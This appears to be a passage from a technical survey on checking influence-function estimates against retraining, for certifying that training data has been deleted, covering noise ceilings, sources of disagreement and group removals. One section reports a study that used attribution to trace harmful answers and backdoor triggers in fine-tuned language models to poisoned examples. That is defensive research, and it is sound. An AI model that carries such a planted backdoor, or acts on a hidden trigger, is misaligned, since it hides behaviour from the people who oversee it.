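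Retraining from scratch avoids confusing the effect of extra training with the effect of deletion, but it introduces new randomness. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this noise is often larger than the effect of removing one example. Averaging over many retrainings reduces the noise and estimates the expected leave-one-out effect.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much the noise lowers a score. They studied the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over many retrainings on random subsets of the data. Let r be the Pearson correlation that an estimate would reach against noise-free outcomes, and let R be the number of retrainings averaged for each subset. Let v be the variance between retrainings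 on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. The observed correlation is then

r / √(1 + v/R).

For three models, v was measured using subsets that contained half the training data. Setting r = 1 in the formula gives the highest Pearson correlation that a perfect estimate could achieve.

| Model and training | v | Ceiling with one retraining | Ceiling with five |
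|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on QNLI, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

So a score of 0.45 for the ResNet-9 could come from comparing a nearly perfect estimate with a noisy reference. Vary and colleagues show that two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate v and correct for it. A second correction removes Spearman correlation's bias when there are few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 without it.

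The ceiling is far lower when only one example is removed. If the effects of individual examples simply add up, the variance between random halves of a dataset with N examples is N/4 times the variance between single removals. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a v of 3.43 for random halves becomes about 43,000 for single removals. A perfect estimate would then score about 0.005 when checked against one retraining from scratch per removed image. Raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take about 180,000 retrainings per image. This calculation applies to randomly chosen images, and the most influential ones would need fewer retrainings.

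In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reply to Basu and colleagues that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy." They argue that removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so detecting the change takes many runs. They report that common attribution methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. A low score against single retraining runs may therefore reflect noise in those runs rather than error in the estimate. However, this defends the estimate as a prediction about many possible models, rather than about the single model a developer releases.

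Averaging over runs can also hide changes that matter to a certificate, because a certificate covers the whole distribution of models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a regression example in which removing one point barely shifts the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) describe two records with the same average effect. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. They propose measuring influence by how easily an observer could tell runs that included a record from runs that did not. Their measure uses the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections that defines a certificate's budget, but it applies to one particular dataset, while a certificate must hold for every forget set.

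Another way to reduce the noise is to retrain with the same random choices, as *MAGIC* (2025) proposes for attribution. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers drew 50 of the 1,024 training sequences at random before computing any influence estimates. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each lacked one of the drawn sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data order, and removing a sequence left its minibatch one example short.

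The researchers averaged both the estimates and the measured effects over the seeds. The mean Spearman correlation across 487 test passages was 0.365 for an existing method and 0.397 for theirs. This is one of the fairer tests of the leave-one-out effect because it used random removals and matched runs. It found real but modest agreement. Without a figure for the variation between matched pairs, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

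### Whether the check itself is at fault

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that the validation procedure may have caused the fragility that Basu and colleagues saw. Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

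The repetition is an improvement, but a difference in method weakens the comparison. Basu and colleagues used the exact Hessian of their network, while Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting the last layer of a classifier is a convex problem like logistic regression, where influence estimates usually work well, so depth would be expected to reduce the estimates' accuracy less. On larger datasets, Epifano and colleagues also saw performance fall sharply as networks grew. Their results therefore cast doubt on the Iris trend but do not overturn the finding for larger networks.

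Their objection to Spearman correlation is easier to accept. They show two plots, one from a small network trained on Iris and one from a network trained on MNIST. The predicted and actual changes match apart from their scale in the Iris plot and differ widely in the MNIST plot, but the Spearman correlation is about 0.85 in both. This is expected because Spearman correlation ignores the size of the changes, and it means a high score is as open to question as a low one.

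They also question retraining from the finished weights. When they removed an example from the Iris data and resumed training, the test loss settled smoothly. On MNIST it jumped sharply, which they take as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. The influence formula describes how that minimum moves, so it has no bearing on a jump to another one. Basu and colleagues had compared this kind of retraining with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, but similar correlations do not show that the two procedures reach the same model. (Starting from the finished weights is only one source of mismatch: Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts.)

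Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the check is flawed, there is no evidence that influence estimates are inaccurate, but they do not claim that the estimates are accurate. For someone who only wants to explore a dataset, the lack of evidence against the estimates may be reason enough to keep using them. But a developer who uses an estimate to support a deletion claim has to show that the estimate works, and showing that the check is flawed does not do that.

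### Language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tested influence functions on three tasks: tracing a harmful answer to the harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, matching a test question to training examples of the same class, and finding the poisoned examples behind a backdoor, a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour.

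One study compared influence estimates with representation similarity, which looks for training examples that produce similar internal activations. For Llama 2, the table shows how often each method's top-ranked example was of the expected kind. DataInf approximates the influence formula and was designed for LoRA.

| Task | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
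| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five classes | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with one trigger | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with five triggers | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

A random pick from the 250 examples would be harmful 8% of the time, so LiSSA did much worse than guessing. That suggests a systematic fault, perhaps that a few benign examples with very large gradients ranked first for almost every question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar in language models, normalises the scores for this reason.

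These are serious failures for anyone hoping to find bad data, but they do not directly measure how accurately the methods predict the effect of deleting data. Li and colleagues mainly scored the methods against the examples they expected to matter. If 20 harmful examples teach the model much the same thing, removing one may change almost nothing, so an accurate influence estimate would rank it low. The researchers also fine-tuned new models on the data each method selected, and on two of the three class-matching datasets, the data selected by representation similarity produced better models. That is evidence about which examples are useful for training, but it does not measure the effect of deleting them.

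Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The first is approximation error. They argue that a LoRA Hessian has curvature in few directions, so once damping is added, its inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, and the influence estimate reduces to a comparison of gradients. Consistent with this, LiSSA scored almost the same as a plain comparison of gradients. But damping multiplies a gradient by 1/(λ + h) in a direction with curvature h. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 10 in a flat direction and about 0.1 in one where h = 10. The inverse can therefore be far from the identity divided by λ in the few curved directions, and *LoRIF* notes that training gradients have most of their energy there. The argument holds only if λ is large compared with the curvature, so it is partly a criticism of the damping. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) tested how errors in the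 curvature affect influence scores and found that more faithful approximations improve them.

The second explanation is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. Li and colleagues tracked the methods throughout training and found that influence estimates had low, unstable accuracy, while representation similarity stayed reliable. The objection is fair because the influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss.

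The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on benign data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and changed its rate of harmful answers by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the parameters equally far but changed the rate by 90.71 points. This is a good reason not to judge a deletion by parameter distance alone. It is a weaker objection to an influence estimate of a test loss, which multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of that loss and so accounts for the direction of the change. In the model that predicts a + b, moving both parameters up by 1 changes the output by 2, while moving one up and the other down by 1 covers the same distance but leaves the output unchanged.

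Later results are mixed. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions could detect two biases in human preference data, towards long answers and towards flattery, with as few as 50 validation examples, while language models struggled at the same task. In *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), controlled retraining of GPT-2-type models showed that influential examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property under study. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* treats influence as a measure of how the trained model responds when a sentence is given more weight, and explicitly not as a direct prediction of retraining without that sentence. That interpretation is sensible for research on grammar, but a deletion claim needs the prediction about retraining.

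### What a validation report should contain

An assessor who receives an influence estimate as evidence of deletion should expect at least the following from whoever validated it:

- The kind of retraining (from scratch, from the finished weights or with the same random choices), its length, and the result of a control run that removed nothing.
- The way the validators chose the test examples and the removals. Some removals should be a random sample drawn before anyone computes the estimates, and some should come from the records that the estimate rates as harmless.
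- The number of retrainings per removal, the variance between retrainings on identical data, and the score that a perfect estimate would reach with that much noise.
- Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and absolute error, including the largest error as well as the average. The error bars should cover both the choice of model and the choice of removals, as they do in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution.
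- The weight decay, the damping, the curvature approximation and the layers included in the calculation.
- For a claim of no influence, a margin fixed in advance below which a change counts as negligible, and a confidence interval for the measured effect that lies inside it. Failing to detect an effect is not enough, because a noisy test will fail to detect almost anything.

Suppose the validators remove 50 randomly chosen examples, with enough retraining to make the noise negligible, and find that every error is below the margin. They can then be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the training examples would have errors above it. In a dataset of a million examples, that could still be nearly 60,000, including the record someone has asked to delete.

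## Why influence estimates and retraining disagree

Checking fifty deletions against retraining shows how large the errors were, but not what caused them. The cause matters for the unchecked deletions. More computation will shrink the error if a solver stopped too early, but not if the formula predicts something other than the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues separated these possibilities by placing four intermediate procedures between retraining from scratch and the influence estimate, each differing from the one before it in one respect.

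In the five-number problem, suppose the developer stopped training early at θ = 5, uses damping of λ = 0.2, and wants to delete the 10.

| Procedure | Resulting θ | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch until convergence | 2.50 | |
| Retraining from the finished weights | 2.50 | 0 (warm-start gap) |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from θ = 5 | 3.00 | 0.50 (proximity gap) |
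| Proximal Bregman response | 4.00 | 1.00 (non-convergence gap) |
| Straight-line approximation to that response | 4.17 | 0.17 (linearization error) |
| The same, from a solver that stops after three steps | 4.22 | 0.05 (solver error) |

The estimate moves the model by 0.78, while retraining moves it by 2.5. The sizes of the five differences always add up to at least the total disagreement. In this example, the differences all have the same sign, so their sizes add up to exactly the total disagreement of 1.72.

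### The five sources of disagreement

The warm-start gap is zero here because the loss has a unique minimum. A gap appears if the model has a second parameter w, which it adds to its prediction for any number with a red tag, and only the 10 is tagged. Training from θ = 0 and w = 0 until convergence then ends at θ = 2.5 and w = 7.5, which fits the 10 exactly. Without the 10, retraining from scratch ends at θ = 2.5 and w = 0, because no other number affects w. Retraining from the finished weights instead leaves w at 7.5, so adding θ and w still recovers the deleted number.

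An assessor can detect a warm-start gap by retraining without the deleted example twice, once from the finished weights and once from scratch, and comparing the two models' outputs, including those for the deleted example. Repeating the run from scratch with different random seeds shows how much of the difference is noise. Koh and Liang retrained their small convolutional network only from its finished weights, so their check could not reveal this gap.

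The proximity gap comes from damping, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² for moving away from the finished weights θˢ. Damping of the usual size may still be too small to make the Hessian safe to invert. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al., 2023) reports that the most negative curvature in its ResNet experiments was about −5, while the regularization was around 10⁻⁴. This is one reason to use the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian. To detect a proximity gap, an assessor can repeat the estimate with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller. In a completely flat direction, dividing λ by ten makes the predicted step ten times as long.

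The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early, because retraining then finishes the training as well as removing the example. Bae and colleagues take out the unfinished training by replacing the training loss with a similar one that the finished weights already minimise. The proximal Bregman response is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − tℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

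where f(xᵢ, θ) is the model's prediction for training input xᵢ. The sum penalises changes in the predictions on the training set. It measures each change by a Bregman divergence,

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ),

which is the amount by which the loss at the new prediction y exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old prediction yˢ. For squared loss this is just ½(y − yˢ)², so the true target drops out. In effect, the model trains on its own earlier predictions in place of the real labels. The term −tℓ(z, θ) rewards a worse fit to the example being deleted, and the penalty on ‖θ − θˢ‖² is the damping again.

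In the five-number problem, the expression is ½(θ − 5)² − (1/5) × ½(θ − 10)² + 0.1(θ − 5)², which is smallest at θ = 4. Retraining also moves the model from 5 towards the mean of the data, but no term in this expression does.

The influence estimate comes from a linear approximation to this response. At θˢ, the two penalties have zero slope and a combined curvature of G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and I is the identity matrix. Balancing the penalties' gradient against the gradient of the deleted example's loss gives Δ ≈ t(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θˢ), the usual damped estimate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the derivation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and note that it does not require training to have converged.

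A control run on all the data will reveal unfinished training, and Bae and colleagues also used one to correct for it. They retrained from the finished weights with and without an example, then added the resulting difference in weights to the finished weights. This raised the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The correction could change the correlations because they applied it to the weights rather than to the test losses.

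Linearization error arises from approximating the response as a straight line from t = 0 to t = 1/N. If halving t does not halve the response, the approximation is poor. Solver error comes from computing the inverse of G + λI only approximately. The usual check is to multiply the solver's answer by G + λI and compare the result with the original gradient, but this can miss large errors in flat directions. Where G + λI has a curvature of 0.001, an error of 1 in the answer changes the product by only 0.001.

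### What Bae and colleagues measured

For each network, Bae and colleagues trained on the full dataset, picked 20 training examples at random, and ran every procedure in the sequence for each deletion. The runs from scratch started from the original initial weights and followed the original batch order for the length of the original training, then continued for half as long again. The runs from the finished weights lasted half as long as the original training. The table shows the average distance between the outputs of successive procedures on the training set. The units differ between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

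| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
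| Small language model, newspaper text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the neural networks, almost all of the disagreement comes from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. Bae and colleagues call these gaps rather than errors because each is the difference between the correct solutions to two different problems. The language model is a partial exception, with a linearization error about a sixth as large as its smallest gap. The small linearization and solver errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because deleting one example out of thousands barely moves the proximal response away from the finished weights. A prediction of no change at all would also be close to that response.

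The correlations are better evidence. They compare the predicted change in test loss with the change each procedure produced on MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

| Network | Proximal Bregman response | Retraining from the finished weights | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
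| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44 could easily arise by chance, so most of the retraining results are indistinguishable from zero. The −0.55 is also weak evidence, because an appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment. The agreement with the proximal response is far too strong to be due to chance, though LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 suggests that the estimates are worse at ranking ordinary examples than at identifying the few with large effects.

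Bae and colleagues also varied the design of a multilayer perceptron. More weight decay reduced every source of disagreement, consistent with Basu and colleagues' findings. But Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship with depth in networks of up to 15 layers, whereas Basu and colleagues had reported that extra layers made the estimates less accurate. These results do not directly conflict, because Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs and Basu and colleagues measured correlations with retraining. Still, the two results and the repeated Iris experiments of Epifano and colleagues leave little support for the idea that depth alone makes an estimate unreliable.

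### Whether the proximal response can support a certificate

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks are not necessarily fragile. In their account, the estimates accurately describe how a model would respond if it had to fit one example less well while otherwise changing as little as possible, which differs from the effect of retraining without that example. This interpretation is now common. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton estimate as the exact influence on the proximal response, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) presents influence estimates for groups of examples as approximations to that response. The damped Gauss-Newton estimate is exact only as a derivative, however, so it only approximates the effect of deleting an example, which is a finite change.

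Influence estimates answer a different question from retraining, but the answer is often good enough for someone searching a dataset. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST, then inspected the examples in order of their influence scores. According to a forum post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, about 60% of the mislabelled examples were among the most suspicious 10%. A person can check whether each flagged image is mislabelled, so a wrong score wastes only a little time. The post recommends influence functions only for forming hypotheses about what a change to the dataset would do.

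A certificate has no such second check, and it should not be based on approximating the proximal response. A certificate's reference procedure uses only the retained set, whereas the proximal response uses the deleted example, the finished weights it helped produce, and the finished model's predictions on every training input, including the deleted one. A developer could therefore compute the proximal response perfectly and still leave information about the deleted data in the model.

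In the five-number problem, if training has fully converged and λ = 0.2, the exact proximal response always equals the undamped influence estimate, which is 2.8 when the deleted number is 10. Someone could therefore work out the deleted number from the response in the same way as from the estimate. Without damping, the response equals the retrained answer, 2.5, whatever the deleted number was, but developers can rarely omit damping for a deep network.

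The red tag is a worse case because the finished model fits the 10 exactly, so the gradient of the loss on the 10 is zero and the influence estimate predicts no change. Retraining from the finished weights and the proximal response also leave w at 7.5. Large networks often fit their training examples almost exactly, so agreement among these three results is weak evidence that a memorised example has gone. A commenter on the forum post says more generally that learning an example and later learning to do badly on it is not equivalent to never having learned it.

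A proof could still use the proximal response as an intermediate step. If a developer can bound the distance from the influence estimate to the response, and the distance from the response to the retrained model, the sum of the two bounds covers the error. But the results of Bae and colleagues suggest that nearly all of the distance lies between the response and the retrained model. For the perceptron on FashionMNIST, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps add up to 3.76, while the linearization and solver errors add up to 0.007. A certificate would need a slightly different comparison, because the runs from scratch lasted longer than the original training, and a developer who had never had the example would presumably have stopped at the usual time.

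### Following the derivative through training

Another diagnosis attributes the disagreement to the path that training takes. Schioppa and colleagues prove that influence functions do not need a convex loss. If training has reached a point where the loss is flat and the Hessian is invertible, then slightly reweighting an example creates a new such point nearby, and the influence formula gives its direction. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that new point. In their experiments with BERT and ResNet models, influence predictions became less accurate as training on the reweighted loss continued, even without randomness. They conclude that an influence estimate can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps. Bae and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this, as they note that stopping after a few steps has much the same effect as a penalty on distance.

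Unrolled differentiation follows the path itself. It applies the chain rule to every training step, so it does not assume that training has converged. Let sₖ be the derivative of the weights after k steps with respect to t, the amount by which we lower the weight of example z. For gradient descent on the full dataset with step size η,

sₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ)sₖ + η∇ℓ(z, θₖ),

where Hₖ is the Hessian at step k. The gradient term is the direct effect of lowering the weight of z at this step, and the factor I − ηHₖ carries forward the effects of earlier steps. (With minibatches, the gradient term appears only when the minibatch contains z.)

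In the five-number problem with η = ½ and a starting value of θ = 0, the predicted change from deleting the 10 is −1, −1.3, −1.35 and −1.325 after one, two, three and four steps. With more steps, it converges to −1.2, the ordinary influence estimate.

The same formula explains why predictions can fail. Positive curvature shrinks earlier effects, while negative curvature magnifies them. With a step size of 0.01, effects along a direction with a curvature of −5 grow by a factor of 1.05 at every step, or about 130 over 100 steps.

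Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function, plus a possible component along directions in which the loss is flat. They do not assume convexity, but the result has several other conditions:

- The loss is smooth, and training ends at a local minimum rather than a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that training can still travel any distance.
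- The weights and the derivative stay bounded throughout.
- At the minimum, the gradient of the deleted example has no component in a flat direction, and every curvature that is not zero stays clear of zero.
- Near the minima, gradient descent converges quickly enough.

These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but they exclude much of what goes wrong in practice. They assume a bounded derivative, which rules out the runaway growth that Schioppa and colleagues describe, and a developer who stops training early has not reached the limit. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between the unrolled and ordinary estimates reached about 90% late in training, but it was lower with larger step sizes.

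The theorem is also about a derivative, which may not predict the effect of a complete deletion. In the red-tag model, training to convergence brings w to 7.5 as long as the 10 has any weight, so the derivative is correctly zero. But if the 10 is removed completely, training from scratch leaves w at zero.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use these derivatives for distributional attribution. They train several models with different random choices, shift each one by its predicted response, and treat the shifted models as samples of what retraining would produce. On the concrete data, Bae and colleagues had found a Pearson correlation of −0.11 between influence estimates and single runs of retraining from scratch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation for single runs, but when they averaged over hundreds of runs for each deletion, the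 correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 90%. They used unrolled differentiation and a slightly different network, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that some of the apparent warm-start gap is noise, and that a good estimate can predict the average retrained model even when it cannot predict any particular one.

A certificate also has to cover the spread of the predictions, because an observer who sees several outputs of the deletion procedure could notice that the spread is wrong even if the average is correct. In the regression example, removing one point mainly makes the predictions vary more, but ordinary influence scores rank a neighbouring point higher because removing the neighbour shifts the mean more.

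This happened in more than one example. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance, the top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, close to the roughly 10% expected from unrelated rankings. Influence functions identified some MNIST digits whose removal reduced the variance, but only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well across random subsets.

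The researchers also found that influence estimates based on EK-FAC often get the size of a change wrong by a large factor, an error that rank correlations cannot detect. They correct it by comparing the approximate curvature with exact Hessian-vector products, which requires no retraining.

### How much a better solver helps

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) obtained large improvements by improving the solver, which should hardly matter if solver error is as small as Bae and colleagues found. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer. At each iteration, it multiplies the current answer by the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, estimated from a minibatch, compares the result with the gradient it should reproduce, and uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than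 200 iterations, while LiSSA can take thousands.

Wang and colleagues scored influence estimates against networks retrained on 100 random halves of the data, averaging over several runs for each half. ASTRA's estimates reached a linear datamodeling score of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the estimates from several models often raised this to 0.6. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging. This improvement was probably so large because EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers.

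Part of the explanation is that the two groups started from different solvers. Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly improved on EK-FAC, which stays inaccurate however long it runs. The structure of the approximation matters. *Better Hessians Matter* tested this on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits and traced most of the error to K-FAC's estimates of the strength of the curvature in each direction, which EK-FAC corrects.

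Bae and colleagues may have measured solver error in a way that hides it. Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after J steps of size α adds roughly 1/(αJ) to the damping. For the settings that Bae and colleagues searched for their perceptrons, this adds 0.002 to 0.1 to an intended damping λ of 0.001. Their solver must therefore have fallen well short of the correct answer in flat directions, where Gauss-Newton curvature is low. But moving in those directions hardly changes the outputs on the training set, which are the outputs that Bae and colleagues compared. The solution they checked the solver against also came from a limited number of gradient steps, which make slow progress in the same directions.

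Flat directions can still matter for test examples. When Wang and colleagues restricted the estimates to directions of high curvature on MNIST and FashionMNIST, agreement with retraining fell substantially. It rose again as the solver made progress in flatter directions. The small solver error that Bae and colleagues found is therefore convincing for outputs on the training set but not for other inputs. An assessor should ask for the solver's remaining error in flat directions separately, or at least check that the predicted changes settle when the solver runs for longer.

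A better solver improves the estimate only where the gradient is nonzero. For the red-tagged 10 the gradient is zero, so multiplying it by the exact inverse of any matrix still gives a predicted change of zero.

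## Predicting the removal of many examples at once

A deletion request usually covers more than one training example. One person may appear in hundreds of photographs, and a poisoning attack can involve thousands of records. Researchers usually estimate the influence of such a set by adding up the estimates for its individual examples. This works when the examples affect the model independently, but it can fail badly when they resemble one another.

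### Why influence estimates add up

To remove a set S, we lower the weight of every member by t = 1/N. The derivation for a single example then gives

Δ_S ≈ t H⁻¹ Σ_{z∈S} ∇ℓ(z, θ*),

which is the sum of the separate estimates. The same H⁻¹ multiplies every gradient, and it describes the curvature with all the training data in place. Each estimate therefore assumes that the rest of the set is still there.

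Duplicates break this assumption. Suppose a parameter w predicts only red-tagged numbers, and the training data contain two red-tagged 10s. A weak penalty of 0.05w² pulls w towards zero. The total loss, ½(w − 10)² + ½(w − 10)² + 0.05w², is smallest at w = 9.52. The minimum is unique and the Hessian is invertible, so only the size of the step can cause an error.

| Method | Change in w without one copy | Change in w without both |
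|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.43 | −9.52 |
| Influence estimates, added up | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Rescaled estimates, added up | −0.43 | −0.87 |
| Newton step on the retained data | −0.43 | −9.52 |

Removing one copy has little effect because the other keeps w nearly unchanged. Checking the copies against retraining one at a time would show an error of only 0.2, but the sum of their estimates misses 95% of the effect of removing both. As the penalty weakens, each copy's estimate approaches zero while the effect of removing both approaches −10. The Newton step correctly predicts the effect of removing both because it uses the curvature that remains after the deletion.

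### Correcting the sum

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the estimated parameter shift but replace the straight-line approximation of the output's response with a quadratic one. Their predicted change in an output f is

∇f(θ*)ᵀΔ_S + ½ Δ_Sᵀ H_f Δ_S,

where H_f is the Hessian of f. Because Δ_S is a sum over examples, the new term is a sum over pairs of examples. If f is a test loss with positive curvature, a pair contributes a positive amount when both examples push the model in similar directions. In the five-number problem, the new term raises the impossible predicted loss of −0.4 to 0.32, against a true loss of 0.125.

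Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of model and dataset, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. They deliberately chose difficult groups, each made up of a random training example and those with the most similar model outputs, usually 400 examples in all. For each combination, they retrained from scratch without each of 50 groups and measured the change in average test loss. The corrected estimate had the highest Spearman correlation with retraining in all six, beating the plain sum by as much as 0.67. The test is useful because groups of similar examples are closer to a real deletion request than random ones. But a high Spearman correlation does not establish that the predicted changes in loss are the right size.

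The correction also leaves Δ_S unchanged. When both red-tagged 10s are removed, it raises the predicted loss on a red-tagged 10 from 0.33 to 0.43, while the true loss is 50. Memorised examples have the same problem in classifiers. Heo and colleagues show that in a two-class classifier, the term for a pair is proportional to the product of the model's errors on the two examples, so it is zero when the model fits either one exactly. An earlier method by Basu, You and Feizi instead corrects the parameter response, where the error for duplicates lies, but its results were unstable in the same tests.

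*Groups Don't Move as One* proposes another correction, which does change the parameter response. It sorts the examples in a group into clusters with similar gradients and computes the predicted parameter shift for each cluster. It then multiplies each shift by its own factor and adds the results, choosing the factors using the curvature that remains once the group is gone. If every factor were one, the sum would be the ordinary estimate. The method is in effect a Newton step restricted to a few directions. For the red-tagged pair there is only one direction, so a single cluster gives the right answer of −9.52.

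The researchers measured accuracy by R², which, unlike a correlation, falls when predictions are too large or too small. Using two clusters instead of one raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 with 1% removed. However, the groups were random and the researchers compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response, so the gains may not carry over to retraining.

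A group's estimate can be near zero because no member matters or because large effects in opposite directions cancel. The spread of the members' individual estimates distinguishes the two cases, and in the same work, groups with more spread tended to have larger errors. A wide spread is therefore a useful warning sign, but the spread does not bound the error, and it is zero for exact duplicates.

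### Differentiating a whole training run

All of these methods start from the finished model and approximate its curvature. *MAGIC* instead differentiates the training run that produced the model. Like unrolled differentiation, it applies the chain rule to every training step, but it works backwards from an output, so one pass gives the influence of every training example on that output:

1. Fix the initial weights, the order of the data and all other random choices, so that the final model depends only on how much weight each training example has. Train the model once and save enough checkpoints to reconstruct any step.
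2. Choose an output, such as the loss on one test image, and compute its gradient with respect to the final weights.
3. Go back one step and restore the weights and minibatch used there. Calculate how the output would have responded, through this step alone, to a small change in the weight of each example in the minibatch.
4. Use the chain rule to turn the gradient from step 2 into a gradient with respect to the weights before this training step. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the start of training.
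5. Add up each example's contributions from all the steps at which it appeared.

For example, suppose we run four steps of gradient descent on the five-number problem, starting from θ = 0 with a step size of ½. From the last step to the first, the contributions to the predicted effect of deleting the 10 are −0.65, −0.35, −0.2 and −0.125. They add up to −1.325, the same as unrolling forwards. The early steps contribute less because later training partly overwrites their effect.

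*MAGIC* reports tests in which the researchers removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model with the same random choices, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images removed, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned using LoRA, the score was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also nearly the right size, while those of the other methods were off by orders of magnitude.

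Part of the gap between MAGIC and the existing methods comes from the choice of reference. MAGIC differentiates the same training run that the reference repeats, whereas the existing methods were designed to predict an average over many runs. Still, a developer who wants to know about one released model needs a prediction for that model's training run, which MAGIC provides.

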